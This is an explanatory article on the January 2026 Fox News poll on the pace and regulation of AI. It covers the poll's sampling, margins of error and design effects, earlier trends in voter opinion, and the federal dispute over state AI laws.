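# The February 2026 Fox News poll on the pace and regulation of AI

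## What the Fox News poll asked and how it was done

In a Fox News poll of January 23-26, 2026, about 6 in 10 registered voters in the United States said that the use of artificial intelligence (AI) was moving too quickly, and 63% said they had little or no confidence in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly.

Fox News (2026) published both results on February 2. Beacon Research, a Democratic polling firm, and Shaw & Company Research, a Republican one, ran the survey (the January poll, from here on) for the network. Using both firms lets a pollster from each side object to slanted questions, though it can't guarantee neutral ones.

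The firms interview registered voters, whether or not they watch Fox. The poll's topline, the document that gives each question's wording and overall results, shows President Trump's approval at 44% and Democrats leading 52% to 46% in the coming elections for Congress (Fox News, 2026). Those results would be unlikely in a poll of Fox's own audience.

The pace question asked whether the use of AI is moving too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace. The confidence question asked how much confidence the voter has in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly. This wording comes from press reports. *To AI or Not To AI?* (Bevan, 2026) quotes the phrases "about the right pace" and "properly regulate AI technology", and Fox's own article paraphrases the rest. Because the pace question is about the *use* of AI, a voter could answer "too quickly" because they think employers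 and schools are adopting chatbots too fast, without having a view on how fast AI companies should build the next model.

### From the voter file to 1,005 interviews

The pollsters start with a national voter file, a list of registered voters that includes phone numbers for many of them. In a methodology statement updated in April 2026, Fox News (2026) names Aristotle, a political data company, as the supplier. The standard sample described in the statement is about 1,200, somewhat larger than January's, but the procedure looks the same, including the ratio of roughly three telephone interviews to every online one.

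The pollsters draw names at random, and each state's share of the sample is proportional to its number of voters. They draw landlines and cellphones separately and remove duplicates so that nobody is selected twice. A random part of the cellphone sample gets a text message with a single-use link, and anyone who completes the survey online is removed from the call list. Live interviewers call everyone else. They try an unanswered number about six times on average over the four days of a national poll.

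In January the pollsters completed 1,005 interviews: 106 by landline, 645 by cellphone and 254 online. Braun Research, a company in Princeton, New Jersey, did the fieldwork. For the online interviews, the pollsters include a question to check that people are paying attention, and they screen for those who rush or give the same answer all the way down a list. They also set quotas by region and by sex (53% women, 47% men).

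Fox then weights the responses, counting some respondents more than others so that the sample matches the population. Suppose voters under 30 make up 15% of the electorate but only 10% of the interviews. Each of them would then count as one and a half people, and everyone else would count as slightly less than one. Fox weights by age, race, education and area. It bases its target for each group's share on the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, the voter file and its own large election surveys.

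Fox does not weight by party. There is a reasonable case for this, because party identification is partly an opinion that changes with events, and fixing it in advance could erase a real shift. The drawback is that a sample can be slightly too Democratic or too Republican by chance. In December 2025, 42% of respondents identified with or leaned toward the Democrats and 41% the Republicans; in January the figures were 41% and 43%. Differences of that size barely affect the AI results. Even if the two parties were 20 points apart on a question, shifting 2% of the sample from one party to the other would change the total by less than half a point.

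Fox released the results in stages, as it usually does. Trump's ratings and the questions on immigration enforcement came out on January 28 and the midterm questions on January 29, and Fox News lists the AI story under February 2. The first two releases covered questions 1 to 50 and Fox held back the rest, so the AI questions almost certainly came after the first fifty. The topline from Fox News (2025) shows that the AI questions also came last in December, just before party identification.

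### The margin of error

Fox gives a margin of error of plus or minus 3 percentage points for the full sample. This is the range within which chance in drawing the sample would move a result 95 times in 100. For a simple random sample the formula is:

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

Here p is the share of people giving a particular answer, written as a decimal, and n is the number of people interviewed. The square root is the standard error, the typical distance between a sample's result and the true figure for the population. The multiplier is 1.96 because about 95% of samples give a result within 1.96 standard errors of the true figure.

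Among 1,005 people, a result of 59%, about what the pace question produced, has a margin of sampling error of about 3 points (1.96 × √(0.59 × 0.41 / 1,005) = 0.0304). Allowing for chance alone, the true figure is between 56% and 62%, so it is still a majority. The 63% on the confidence question also has a margin of about 3 points, which gives a range of 60% to 66%.

The margin of error is larger for subgroups. Fox publishes a group's results only if it contains at least 100 people, and at 100 the formula gives about ±10 points. A reported 52% in a group that small could be 42% or 62%, so nobody can tell whether it is a majority. The gap between two such groups has an even larger margin, about 14 points (the square root of 10² + 10²), because both numbers are uncertain. Careless readers of this poll will most often make mistakes with the crosstabs, the tables that break results down by age,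 sex, party and so on.

### What the margin leaves out

The formula accounts only for chance in who gets sampled. Fox warns that question wording and order can also influence results, and the January topline contains a good example of the effect of wording. Fox asked whether voters favored abolishing ICE, the federal immigration enforcement agency, "or don't you know enough to say?", and 22% said they didn't know enough. Two questions earlier, when Fox asked whether local governments should have to cooperate with ICE and didn't offer that option, 1% said they didn't know.

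The AI questions seem to have worked like the second of these. The confidence answers add up to 99%, which leaves almost no room for the undecided. For *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), Pew Research Center asked adults in mid-February whether AI was advancing too quickly and did offer "not sure" as an answer, which 16% chose. Even so, 63% said "too quickly", slightly more than in the Fox poll, and 19% were content with the pace, compared with about 3 in 10 in the Fox poll. The two surveys also differ in wording and population, so this isn't a clean test, but it suggests that the "too quickly" answer is fairly solid and that some of the voters who told Fox the pace was right had no strong view.

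The effect of question order is harder to assess. Before the AI questions, voters rated Trump on twelve issues (a majority approved on only one, border security) and answered questions about immigration raids, military action in Venezuela and the purchase of Greenland. These questions may have annoyed some voters and made them less confident in the federal government's ability to regulate AI, but they may also have made Trump supporters more confident in it. Without a second version of the interview that put the AI questions first, there is no way to tell how much the order mattered or in which direction.

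Six calls help reduce the number of people who never answer, and weighting corrects for differences in age, race, education and area between them and those who do, but not for differences that those four variables don't capture. This is a particular concern for the confidence question. People who distrust institutions may also be more likely to ignore a stranger's call or a text with a link, in which case the 63% figure is too low.

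The last omission is the uncertainty that weighting adds. When some people count for more than others, the result depends more on fewer people, so the sample behaves as if it were smaller. Statisticians express this as a design effect, the factor by which the variance grows compared with a simple random sample of the same size. The margin of error grows by the square root of that factor. Light weighting adds little uncertainty. In the example above, where young voters count one and a half times, the design effect is only 1.03.

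Including the design effect widens the margin of error in other polls. Civiqs' *National Politics Survey* (2025), with 1,113 registered voters, has a design effect of 1.10 and a margin of ±3.1 points that accounts for it. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 1,330 adults, has a design effect of 1.68, which raises a margin of 2.7 points to about 3.5. The AP-NORC Center (2026) gives a margin of ±3.9 points for a February poll of 1,156 adults, where the formula without a design effect would give 2.9.

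Fox's stated margin of ±3 points almost certainly leaves out the effect of weighting. The full-sample figure can't settle this, because Fox rounds it. For a result of 50%, where the margin is widest, the plain formula, which ignores weighting, gives 3.1 points for 1,005 people, and rounding could conceal a design effect of nearly 1.3. The margins Fox prints for questions put to only part of the sample are more informative, because they match the plain formula too closely to leave room for weighting. In January, Fox gave ±4 for a follow-up question to the 59% who had called ICE too aggressive, about 593 people, and the formula gives 4.0. In December, it gave ±4.5 for a question to the 48% who used AI at least a few times a month (the formula gives 4.5) and ±3.5 for one to the 73% who had ever used it (3.6).

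The true margin is wider by an amount that depends on the design effect, which Fox does not state. Fox calls its weights "minor", and quotas on sex and region leave less to correct afterward, so a figure near Civiqs's is more plausible than one near Annenberg's. The table shows the margin under each for a result of 50%.

| People interviewed | Plain formula | Design effect of 1.10 | Design effect of 1.68 |
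|---|---|---|---|
| 1,005 | ±3.1 | ±3.2 | ±4.0 |
| 500 | ±4.4 | ±4.6 | ±5.7 |
| 250 | ±6.2 | ±6.5 | ±8.0 |
| 100 | ±9.8 | ±10.3 | ±12.7 |

Both headline results remain majorities in even the worst of these cases. Small subgroups, already shaky, get shakier.

### Registered voters, all adults and the change of survey mode

The Fox News poll surveyed registered voters, while many of the AI polls that journalists compare it with cover all adults. People who aren't registered tend to be younger, and younger voters in the Fox poll were less likely than older ones to say AI was moving too fast. A poll of all adults would therefore probably find a slightly smaller share saying so.

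Polling registered voters instead of all adults changes the result only slightly, though. Suppose one adult in five is not registered. If 60% of registered adults and 50% of unregistered adults said "too quickly", the figure for all adults would be 58%. The choice of population can matter far more on other subjects. In April 2026, Marquette Law School (2026) found Democrats ahead in the race for Congress by 4 points among registered voters and by 10 among likely voters in the same poll. But people who vote and people who stay home differ sharply on that question, and a few points decide the outcome. On AI, a difference of two or three points between a poll of voters and a poll of adults is not evidence that anyone has changed their mind.

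Fox polled only by telephone until January 2024, when it added online interviews. This change in survey mode, or how people are interviewed, complicates any comparison with its 2023 results. Fox notes that the online wording may differ slightly from the telephone wording for clarity. A Pew Research Center questionnaire (2025) shows how the two modes can differ. Online, people see the answer options and can leave a question blank. By telephone, an interviewer reads the options aloud and may record "don't know" but must not read it out. People may also be more guarded, or more polite, when speaking to an interviewer.

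Only a quarter of the January interviews were online, which limits their effect on the totals. If online respondents answered 8 points differently than they would have by telephone, the overall result would move by 2 points, which is still enough to matter when measuring a small change. In April 2023, 59% of voters had little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI, according to Fox News' *Joe Concha predicts 'arms race' to weaponize artificial intelligence* (2023). The January 2026 figure is 4 points higher. With about 1,000 people in each poll, the margin of error for that difference is a little over 4 points before any allowance for weighting or the new mode, so the rise could easily be due to chance. The similarity of the two figures is more informative, given that the earlier poll was taken under a different president and had no online interviews.

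## 2023 to 2025: voters use AI more and worry about it more

Fox began polling voters about AI in April 2023, five months after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT. In March, well-known technologists had published a letter calling for a six-month pause in the development of advanced AI. In May, as TechSpot recounted, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton left Google with a warning about the technology, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called for regulation. Public unease was growing even before the letter. In February, Monmouth University (2023) found 55% of Americans at least somewhat worried that AI could one day threaten humanity's existence, up from 44% in 2015.

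### The first Fox polls, in spring 2023

In the April poll, Fox News (2023) found that only half of voters were at least somewhat familiar with AI or programs like ChatGPT. Voters overall were more likely to call AI bad for society than good, by 46% to 38%. Those familiar with it leaned toward "good" by 6 points, so the unfamiliar half must have leaned toward "bad" by about 22 points. The familiar half was also younger, more educated and more male than the rest, and such people may have liked AI better from the start, so the gap doesn't establish that people warm to AI as they get to know it.

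Familiarity with AI made much less difference to whether voters wanted regulation. Among voters familiar with the technology, 78% thought it was important for the federal government to regulate AI, compared with 73% of those who weren't. Fox News' *Regulate AI?* also reports a modest party gap, with 82% of Democrats and 71% of Republicans considering regulation important. Only 39% of all voters were confident that the government could regulate AI properly.

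In May, Fox asked half of its sample, about 500 people, how concerned they were about AI, and 56% said they were "extremely" or "very" concerned. The other possible answers were "not very" and "not at all". Without a "somewhat" option, mildly worried voters had to choose between "very" and "not very", which makes the result hard to compare with polls that offer a middle option.

AI tied with climate change for 11th place in a list of 15 worries, according to Fox News. A quarter of voters had used a tool like ChatGPT, including 44% of those under 35 and 9% of those over 65. Voters under 35 were also among the least worried about AI. Of all voters, 86% expected AI to change life in the United States within a few years.

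### Opinion improves, then worsens

By June 2025 the share calling AI good for society had risen 5 points to 43%, while the share calling it bad had barely moved, at 47%. Daron Shaw, the Republican pollster on Fox's bipartisan polling team, told Fox News there had been "a slight increase in comfort and positivity". That increase was gone by the poll of November 14-17, 2025, in which 37% called AI good for society.

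| Share of voters who | Spring 2023 | June 2025 | November 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| call AI good for society | 38% | 43% | 37% | not asked |
| are extremely or very concerned about AI | 56% | not asked | not asked | 63% |
| use AI at least a few times a month | not asked | 42% | not asked | 48% |
| have never used AI | 74% | 38% | not asked | 27% |

Chance alone would rarely produce a 6-point drop between two polls of this size, since the margin of error for the difference is a little over 4 points. A change in the question's context might have contributed. In November, voters rated society as one of several items, including their mental health and careers, and thinking about the others may have affected their answer.

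But another pollster found the same rise and fall. RMG Research asks registered voters whether programs like ChatGPT are good or bad for America. In Napolitan News Service's *Survey of 1,000 Registered Voters* (2025), "good" led by 1 point in June 2023, by 20 in July 2025 and by 1 again in December 2025. Two series with three readings each are limited evidence, but both show opinion of AI getting worse in the second half of 2025.

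Voters viewed AI more favorably when they thought about their own lives. Balara (2025) reported for Fox in *How do voters feel about AI?* that 50% of voters in the November poll called AI good for their day-to-day life, 13 points more than called it good for society. Among employed voters, 51% thought AI was good for their current job and 39% thought it was bad. For their long-term career, 43% thought it was good and 48% thought it was bad. Asked about the whole economy, 58% of voters expected AI to eliminate more jobs than it created over the next five years, and 10% expected the opposite.

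The share of voters who feared for their own jobs is less clear. The Fox article says 3 in 10 employed voters were extremely or very concerned, but the highest figure for any group it lists as especially worried is 26%. Both figures can't be right if they describe the same people. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an April survey of all adults, found that 56% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs overall, while 21% of those with a job were very or somewhat concerned that AI would make it obsolete. In both polls, people were more pessimistic about the job market than about their own jobs.

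Opinion also varied with education and income. College graduates were more likely than other voters to call AI good on every item in the November poll, by 10 points for society and by 15 for their current job. Quinnipiac found a wider gap by income. In households earning more than $200,000, 60% of people expected AI to do more good than harm in their daily lives and 30% expected more harm. In households earning under $50,000, 26% expected more good and 59% expected more harm.

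### The December 2025 poll

Fox interviewed 1,001 registered voters on December 12-15, 2025. Forty-eight percent used AI at least a few times a month, up 6 points from June, and 16% used it daily. The share who had never used AI fell 11 points in the same six months, from 38% to 27%. In May 2023 it was about three in four. A November poll of registered voters by TechNet, a technology industry group, also found that 48% used AI at least a couple of times a month (*National Tracking Poll*, 2025).

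When Fox asked regular users what they mainly did with AI, 24% mentioned research or learning, 15% asking questions, 12% work, and 10% help with writing. Voters under 30 were three times as likely as those 65 and older to use AI monthly.

Concern also rose 7 points, to 63%. Only half of the 2023 sample was asked the question, so the margin of error for the rise is about 5 points, or nearly 7 if Fox's weighting adds as much uncertainty as Annenberg's does. The December poll also included online interviews, which the 2023 poll did not. Concern probably did increase, but it is uncertain by how much.

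The timing of the rise in worry is also uncertain, because Fox has no reading between May 2023 and December 2025. Pew Research Center (2025) more often asked a related question, whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited. The share who were more concerned rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in summer 2023, then stayed close to that level (51% in August 2024, 50% in June 2025). Fox's first reading came during the increase Pew found, so part of the rise Fox measured may have happened within months of that reading. But Pew's question measures the balance between concern and excitement, which could have stayed the same even if people became more worried.

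*Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that concern has risen most since 2023 among voters under 30 and liberals, both up 13 points, followed by independents, up 11. With samples this small, a 13-point increase in a single group could be chance. Still, voters under 30 use AI more than any other age group, so it would be hard to argue from these numbers that using AI makes people worry less about it.

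AI ranked eighth among the ten concerns on the December list, below inflation (90%), healthcare prices (86%) and the federal deficit (71%), and above climate change (58%) and illegal immigration (57%). Thirty-two percent of voters were *extremely* concerned about AI, about half the share who said the same about inflation.

Fox also asked how AI would affect income inequality over the next five years. Forty-four percent thought it would increase inequality, 20% thought it would decrease it and 35% expected little difference. More than 4 in 10 Democrats, Republicans and independents alike expected an increase. So did 49% of voters earning $50,000 or more, compared with 37% of those earning less. That is a little surprising, because in November the higher-income group was also more likely to think well of AI. Perhaps some of them expect to benefit from a wider gap. Views differed more by age,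 with 54% of voters under 30 expecting inequality to grow, compared with 33% of those 65 and older.

### Care or speed

The best-known result of Fox's December poll comes from a question that made people choose between two goals for US policy on AI development. Eighty percent said the top priority should be "careful development to address potential risks and effects within the United States", while 19 percent chose "rapid advancement to maintain a global lead ahead of China and other nations".

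Most voters in every group Fox reports on chose care, with larger majorities among women, Democrats, liberals and voters under 30 than among men, Republicans, conservatives and voters 65 and older. Fox varied the order of the two answers, so the result doesn't depend on which came first. The wording probably did favor care, because few people will say they oppose being careful, and voters who wanted both care and a lead over China had to choose one. The 80% figure is good evidence that racing China was not most voters' first priority for AI, but weaker evidence about what they would accept if care had a clear downside, such as losing that race.

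The December question about careful development also doesn't measure views on pace, although Fox's headline said voters wanted to "go slow". Development can be both careful and fast, and a voter can want more testing of new models without objecting to how quickly people are adopting existing ones. In December, younger voters were more likely than older ones to want careful development, but in the January poll they were less likely to say that the use of AI was moving too quickly. If both questions measured the same attitude, the age gap should run in the same direction.

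### No agreement on who should regulate

In its December poll, Fox News (2025) asked voters who they "trust most to regulate the development and use of artificial intelligence". Twenty-eight percent chose the tech industry, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. Another 11% said AI should not be regulated.

The industry's lead is within the margin of error, which is about 4 points for the gap between two answers to this question. The lead is also partly due to the answer choices, because people who wanted a public regulator were split among three government answers, while industry had only one. Together the three government answers got 61%, more than twice the industry's share. Fox didn't offer a federal agency or an independent expert body, either of which might have drawn people away from all four answers.

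Choosing the industry isn't much of an endorsement either, because a voter who trusts none of the options much can still trust the industry most. In November, the progressive advocacy group Demand Progress asked likely voters whether they trusted AI companies to make safety enough of a priority. Its *National AI Toplines* (2025) reports that 70% distrusted them, including 58% of Republicans. The remaining 30% is close to the 28% who chose the industry in Fox's poll.

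In answer to the two December questions, 80% of voters chose careful development, but 39% chose either the tech industry or no regulation over any part of government. At least 19% must therefore have wanted AI companies to be careful without trusting any part of government most to ensure it. At most 61% wanted both careful development and a public regulator, and they disagreed about which one. A politician who promises caution can appeal to four voters in five, but only about a quarter chose Congress as the regulator, and about a quarter chose the states.

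Even so, 69% of adults in Quinnipiac's April survey thought the government was not doing enough to regulate AI, and 15% disagreed. People may well accept a regulator who isn't their first choice. Fox asked about trust, so its results can't show which arrangements they would refuse.

### The fight over state AI laws

The 2025 debate in Washington was also about who should regulate AI. It centered on preemption, the principle that a valid federal law overrides conflicting state laws. Congress can preempt state laws by passing a statute, and a federal agency can do so by issuing rules that a statute authorizes.

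Republicans in Congress first tried to impose a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation by attaching it to President Trump's tax and spending bill. Supporters argued that differing state rules would make it harder for American companies to compete with China. WCCB Charlotte's *Senate strikes AI provision from GOP bill after uproar from the states* reported that opponents called it a gift to an industry that wanted to avoid accountability. Opponents included most Republican governors and a group of parents whose children had died after online harms. In PBS's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*, a Florida mother describes the moratorium as "a license to develop and market dangerous products with impunity".

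The two sides also disagreed about what the provision would do. According to Insurance Journal (2025), under the Senate version, states that regulated AI would have lost access only to a new $500 million fund for AI infrastructure. Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the top Democrat on the committee responsible, argued that the wording also put a $42 billion broadband program at risk (Senate Commerce Committee, *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*). According to the same source, opponents included 17 Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general.

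Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, the provision's sponsor, negotiated a weaker version with Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee. The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from Big Beautiful Bill* (2025) notes that the moratorium had by then shrunk to five years. Axios' *Senate strips AI moratorium* (2025) reported that Blackburn then abandoned the agreement and offered an amendment to remove the moratorium entirely. The Senate Press Gallery's floor log (2025) records that the Senate adopted the amendment at 4:24 a.m. on July 1, by 99 votes to 1, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina against. Cruz must have voted to remove his own provision, so the count shows that the moratorium could no longer pass but overstates how united senators were on the principle.

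Trump turned to an executive order shortly after another attempt at a moratorium failed in Congress, according to *Trump Signs Executive Order to Preempt State AI Laws* (Arroyo, 2025). By then California had adopted SB 53, which requires developers of the most advanced models to publish their safety plans. Trump signed the order on December 11, the day before Fox's December interviews began.

In the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Trump mainly argues that the United States is in a race with adversaries and that companies can't win it under "a patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes", which he says is hardest on start-ups. He also objects that some state laws push companies to build ideological bias into their models, citing a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination, and that some regulate business beyond the state's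 borders. The trade association NetChoice made the same argument about small companies in Route Fifty's *Trump signs order targeting ‘cumbersome’ state AI regulation* (2025).

The executive order works indirectly because it can't preempt state laws by itself. Trump gave the Attorney General 30 days to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department 90 days to list the laws it considers "onerous". States on the list would lose access to part of their federal broadband money, and other agencies would consider attaching similar conditions to their grants. Trump also told the Federal Trade Commission to explain when its ban on deceptive business practices overrides state laws that require AI models to alter truthful answers. The order also calls for a draft law that would preempt conflicting state laws. The draft can't preempt state rules on child safety or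 on a state's own use of AI, but those exemptions apply only to the proposed law, not to the task force's lawsuits.

The strongest objection to the order is that it directs officials to act against state laws before there is a national standard. Trump acknowledges in the text that none exists yet. Critics of the July moratorium had similarly argued that states need to be free to protect their residents as long as there is no strong federal standard. If the lawsuits and funding threats succeeded before Congress passed anything, some existing protections would disappear with nothing to replace them. The administration replies that the burden on companies is growing now. HSToday's *White House Issues Executive Order to Establish National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* reports that its evidence includes more than 1,000 AI bills in state legislatures. But most bills that are introduced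 never become law, so this count is weak evidence of what companies actually have to comply with.

Fox didn't ask about the order, and its December results don't clearly favor either side. The order's stated aim, American dominance in AI with minimal regulation, resembles the "rapid advancement" that 19% of voters put first. But 35% trusted either Congress or the president most to regulate AI, compared with 26% for the states. The president alone drew 11%, while Trump's approval in the same poll was 44%, so at least three quarters of those who approved of him preferred another regulator or none.

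Fox interviewed voters again on January 23-26, 2026, six weeks after the order. The Commerce Department's list wasn't due until March, and the White House didn't send Congress its framework for a national law until March 20, according to eWeek's *Trump Releases Federal AI Blueprint to Shape US Tech Policy* (2026). When voters gave their opinion of federal AI regulation in January, the government had moved against state rules but had not yet proposed its own.

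## January 2026: why 6 in 10 voters said AI was moving too quickly

In the January poll, 59% of registered voters said the use of AI was moving too quickly, 33% said it was moving at about the right pace and 6% said too slowly. The exact figures appear in FiftyPlusOne's weekly polling roundup, *Americans want AI for work, but oppose data centers near home*. Fox News rounded 59% to "6 in 10" in its article, and a one-line summary on its polling page turned that into "60%", so both percentages circulate.

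The summary also says that AI is "advancing" too quickly, although the question was about its use. Draeger (2026), in *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence*, went further, writing that voters think AI is moving "too fast for the government to properly regulate it". Fox asked about pace and regulation in separate questions. Voters may think AI is spreading too fast through schools, for example, without having any complaint about regulators, and those who doubt Washington may do so on every subject.

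### Who was more likely to say "too quickly"

Women, White voters, voters 65 and older, and Democrats were more likely to say "too quickly" than men, nonwhite voters, voters under 30 and Republicans. Fox's article gives no percentages for these groups, but two other polls give some idea of the size of the differences. Both asked whether AI was "advancing" too quickly. In Pew Research Center's February survey, 68% of women and 58% of men said it was. In YouGov's July poll, 68% of Democrats, 65% of independents and 56% of Republicans said so. Pew also found majorities among White, Hispanic, Asian and Black adults, with the smallest among Black adults.

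Women expected worse from AI than men did. In Pew's survey, 33% of women thought it would affect them personally for the worse over the next 20 years, and 17% for the better. Men were about evenly split, with 27% expecting worse and 29% better. Avoiding AI doesn't seem to explain why women object more, since 47% of women and 50% of men used chatbots, although men were more likely to use them daily (27% to 20%).

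Fox found older voters more likely than younger ones to say AI was moving "too quickly", but in Pew's survey the share was between 61% and 65% in every age group.

### Most voters had noticed little effect on themselves

Fox also asked voters whether AI had personally helped them, harmed them or not made much difference in their lives. Fifty-three percent said it had not made much difference, 26% said it had helped and 20% said it had harmed them. Fathers (46%) and men under 45 (43%) were among the most likely to say it had helped, and nonwhite women (33%) and mothers (29%) were the most likely to say it had harmed them. Voters under 30 were more likely than voters overall to report help (45%) and harm (28%).

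The 53% of voters who answered "not much difference" about AI were probably doing more than picking the neutral option out of habit. Earlier in the same interviews, voters answered a similar question about the Trump administration's economic policies. Only 37% said the policies had made little difference to them, while 43% said they had been hurt (Fox News, 2026).

A later poll found people happier with AI's effect on them. Narrative Strategies (2026), a public affairs firm, surveyed 1,033 registered voters online in June. Forty-six percent said AI was making their day-to-day life better, 36% saw no real difference and 11% said it was making their life worse. But 38% of respondents used AI every day, compared with 16% in Fox's December poll. Use may have grown in six months, but the firm also recruited people through an online sample exchange. People who sign up to take surveys there probably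 use AI more than most, so the 46% is likely too high for voters as a whole.

Most voters who said AI was moving "too quickly" did not feel harmed by it. That answer came from 59% of voters, while 20% felt harmed. Even if everyone who felt harmed said "too quickly", at least 39% of voters gave that answer without feeling harmed, or about two-thirds of those who gave it. Some of them may even have felt helped.

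The overlap with the 53% who noticed little difference is less certain. It must be at least 12% of voters, because 59% and 53% add up to 112%. If those who noticed little difference were as likely as everyone else to say "too quickly", the overlap would be 31%.

### Why unaffected voters might still object

Fox didn't ask voters why they thought the pace was too fast, but other surveys make some explanations more likely than others.

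One possible explanation is that people answer the pace question with the country in mind. In Pew's February survey, 40% expected AI to have a negative effect on society over 20 years, and 31% expected a negative effect on themselves. The difference is larger for jobs. In Quinnipiac University's telephone poll of 1,397 adults on March 19-23, 70% thought AI would reduce the number of job opportunities, while 30% of those with a job worried AI would make their own job obsolete. Someone who feels safe at work can still object to a pace they think will put others out of work.

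This explanation fits some groups better than others. Women, White adults and Democrats are more pessimistic about AI's effect on society than men, nonwhite adults and Republicans, and they are also more likely to say AI is moving too fast. But adults under 30 are the most pessimistic of all. In Pew's survey, 48% of them expected a negative effect on society, compared with 37% of people 50 and older. Yet they were no more likely than older adults to say AI was advancing too quickly, so something besides worry about society must be affecting their answers.

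People may also be judging AI by what they expect to happen next. Fox's question about personal effects was about the past, while a complaint about speed is often about where things are heading. Quinnipiac asked about both current effects and expectations in April 2025 and March 2026. The share who thought AI affected their daily lives "a lot" hardly changed and was 21% in March, while the share who thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% to 55%. Personal experience therefore can't have driven much of that rise.

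Surprise might play a part too. Fifty-one percent of adults told Quinnipiac that AI development was moving faster than they had expected, 38% said about as fast and 8% said not as fast. Women were more likely than men to say "faster" (56% to 45%), and Democrats more likely than Republicans (58% to 51%), which matches the pattern on pace. But some people who were surprised by the speed may welcome it, and some who expected it may still dislike it. Surprise also can't explain everything, because the share who called the pace too fast in the Fox and Pew polls was larger than the 51% who told Quinnipiac it was faster than they had expected.

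Distrust of AI fits the age pattern in the Fox poll better than worry about society does. In a February poll for The Economist, YouGov (2026) found that 58% of Americans had little or no trust in AI and 35% trusted it a fair amount or a great deal. Younger adults trusted it more than older ones, and Republicans more than Democrats. Younger adults and Republicans were also less likely to tell Fox that AI was moving too quickly. Quinnipiac found the same age pattern when it asked about information generated by AI. Twenty-six percent of Generation Z (born 1997 to 2008) trusted it most or almost all of the time, compared with 15% of baby boomers. But Democrats and Republicans trusted such information about equally, so trust is a better explanation for the age difference than for the party difference.

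Lack of experience with AI explains less of this concern than one might expect. In the YouGov poll, 63% had used AI but only 23% used it regularly, which means many people are judging the pace of something they rarely use. If more use made people comfortable with the pace, the groups that use AI most would be less likely to object. But in Pew's survey, 70% of Asian adults used chatbots, compared with 46% of White adults, and about six in ten or more of both groups said AI was advancing too quickly. Adults under 50 used chatbots much more than older adults and were just as likely to say this.

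### What the question left open

Voters who said "too quickly" told Fox very little about what should happen instead. The question was also about the *use* of AI, not the training of new models.

This may not matter much for the overall result, since Pew got a similar one when it asked about AI "advancing". Many people probably answer both questions from the same general feeling that AI is arriving too fast. So it is risky to cite either number as support for a specific policy, such as a limit on training new models, that many respondents may never have thought about.

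The middle answer, "about the right pace", is easy for people without a strong view to choose because it is moderate and commits them to nothing. As the comparison with Pew suggested, some of Fox's 33% probably chose it because there was no "not sure" option. The middle answer drew 24% in YouGov's July poll. But an easy middle answer should also draw people away from "too quickly", so offering it probably didn't exaggerate discontent in the Fox poll.

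The question also didn't mention any downside of slowing down. If AI spread more slowly, people might wait longer for better medical tools, or companies might lose business to foreign competitors. A poll for Politico shows how much mentioning a cost can change people's answers, although that cost came from building AI infrastructure, not from slowing AI down. Thirty-seven percent of respondents supported a new data center in their area. According to Draeger, support fell to 23% if the data center would add $5 a month to their energy bill, and to 12% at $50. (FiftyPlusOne puts the first drop slightly lower, at nearly a third of supporters.) Some of the 59% would probably change their answer if slowing AI cost them $5 a month, but nobody knows how many.

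Finally, Fox didn't say who would slow AI down, and naming a politician can change people's answers considerably. In a February experiment that FiftyPlusOne describes, YouGov asked half its respondents about a new website offering discounts on prescription drugs, and 57% approved. The other half read the same description with only the website's name, TrumpRx.gov, added, and 41% approved. The 16-point difference is good evidence that people were partly responding to Trump.

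Something similar may happen with AI. In December, CBS News (2025) asked adults whether the Trump administration was focusing too much, about the right amount or not enough on promoting AI development. The split was much closer than the one on pace, with 45% saying "too much", 43% "right amount" and 12% "not enough". But when YouGov asked in February about companies' investment in AI, 54% said it was too much, 22% the right amount and 4% too little. So naming who is responsible doesn't always shrink the critical majority, and may do so mainly when people already have strong feelings about whoever is named. These questions also differ in other ways, so unlike the TrumpRx experiment, they can't isolate the effect of the name.

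### Younger voters in December and January

The results of the two questions differ most clearly by age. In December, voters under 30 were more likely than older voters to choose careful development over staying ahead of China, but in January they were less likely to say AI was moving "too quickly".

These answers don't contradict each other if voters answered the questions as asked. For example, a 22-year-old student might use a chatbot every day and worry that there will be no entry-level jobs when she graduates. She could tell Fox that the use of AI is moving at about the right pace and still want companies to develop it carefully. A retired engineer of 70 might be tired of talking to automated phone systems but want the United States to have better AI than China. He could say "too quickly" in January and choose "rapid advancement" in December.

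Other surveys suggest that both characters are realistic. Young voters were more likely than average to say AI had helped them, but Generation Z was also the most pessimistic about work in Quinnipiac's March poll, with 81% expecting AI to reduce job opportunities, compared with 66% of baby boomers. The age gap in the January poll largely disappears in other surveys when the question is about AI's development or progress instead of its use. Pew found almost no difference by age on whether AI was advancing too quickly, and 54% of both Generation Z and baby boomers told Quinnipiac that AI was developing faster than they expected. The change of subject from development to use therefore probably explains part of the reversal.

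Naming China could explain another part, if it made speed more attractive to older voters especially. Quinnipiac didn't ask about China, but it found that older people were more open to military uses of AI. Fifty-three percent of baby boomers supported the military using AI in surveillance for security purposes, compared with 36% of Generation Z. An answer option about staying ahead of a rival may appeal to the same people.

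A June poll by Narrative Strategies provides a rough check on how much mentioning China mattered overall. It asked whether the United States needed to move "quickly" on AI to lead the world and secure its benefits, or "carefully" to understand and manage its risks. Twenty-five percent chose "quickly", 68% chose "carefully" and 7% were unsure. In Fox's December poll, which did mention China, 19% chose speed and 80% chose care. If mentioning China had strongly increased support for speed, one would expect Fox's figure for speed to be the higher of the two. But Narrative Strategies used a different kind of sample with more frequent AI users, offered a "not sure" answer and promised benefits as well as leadership, any of which could have raised support for speed. Mentioning China could also have swayed older voters without changing the total much.

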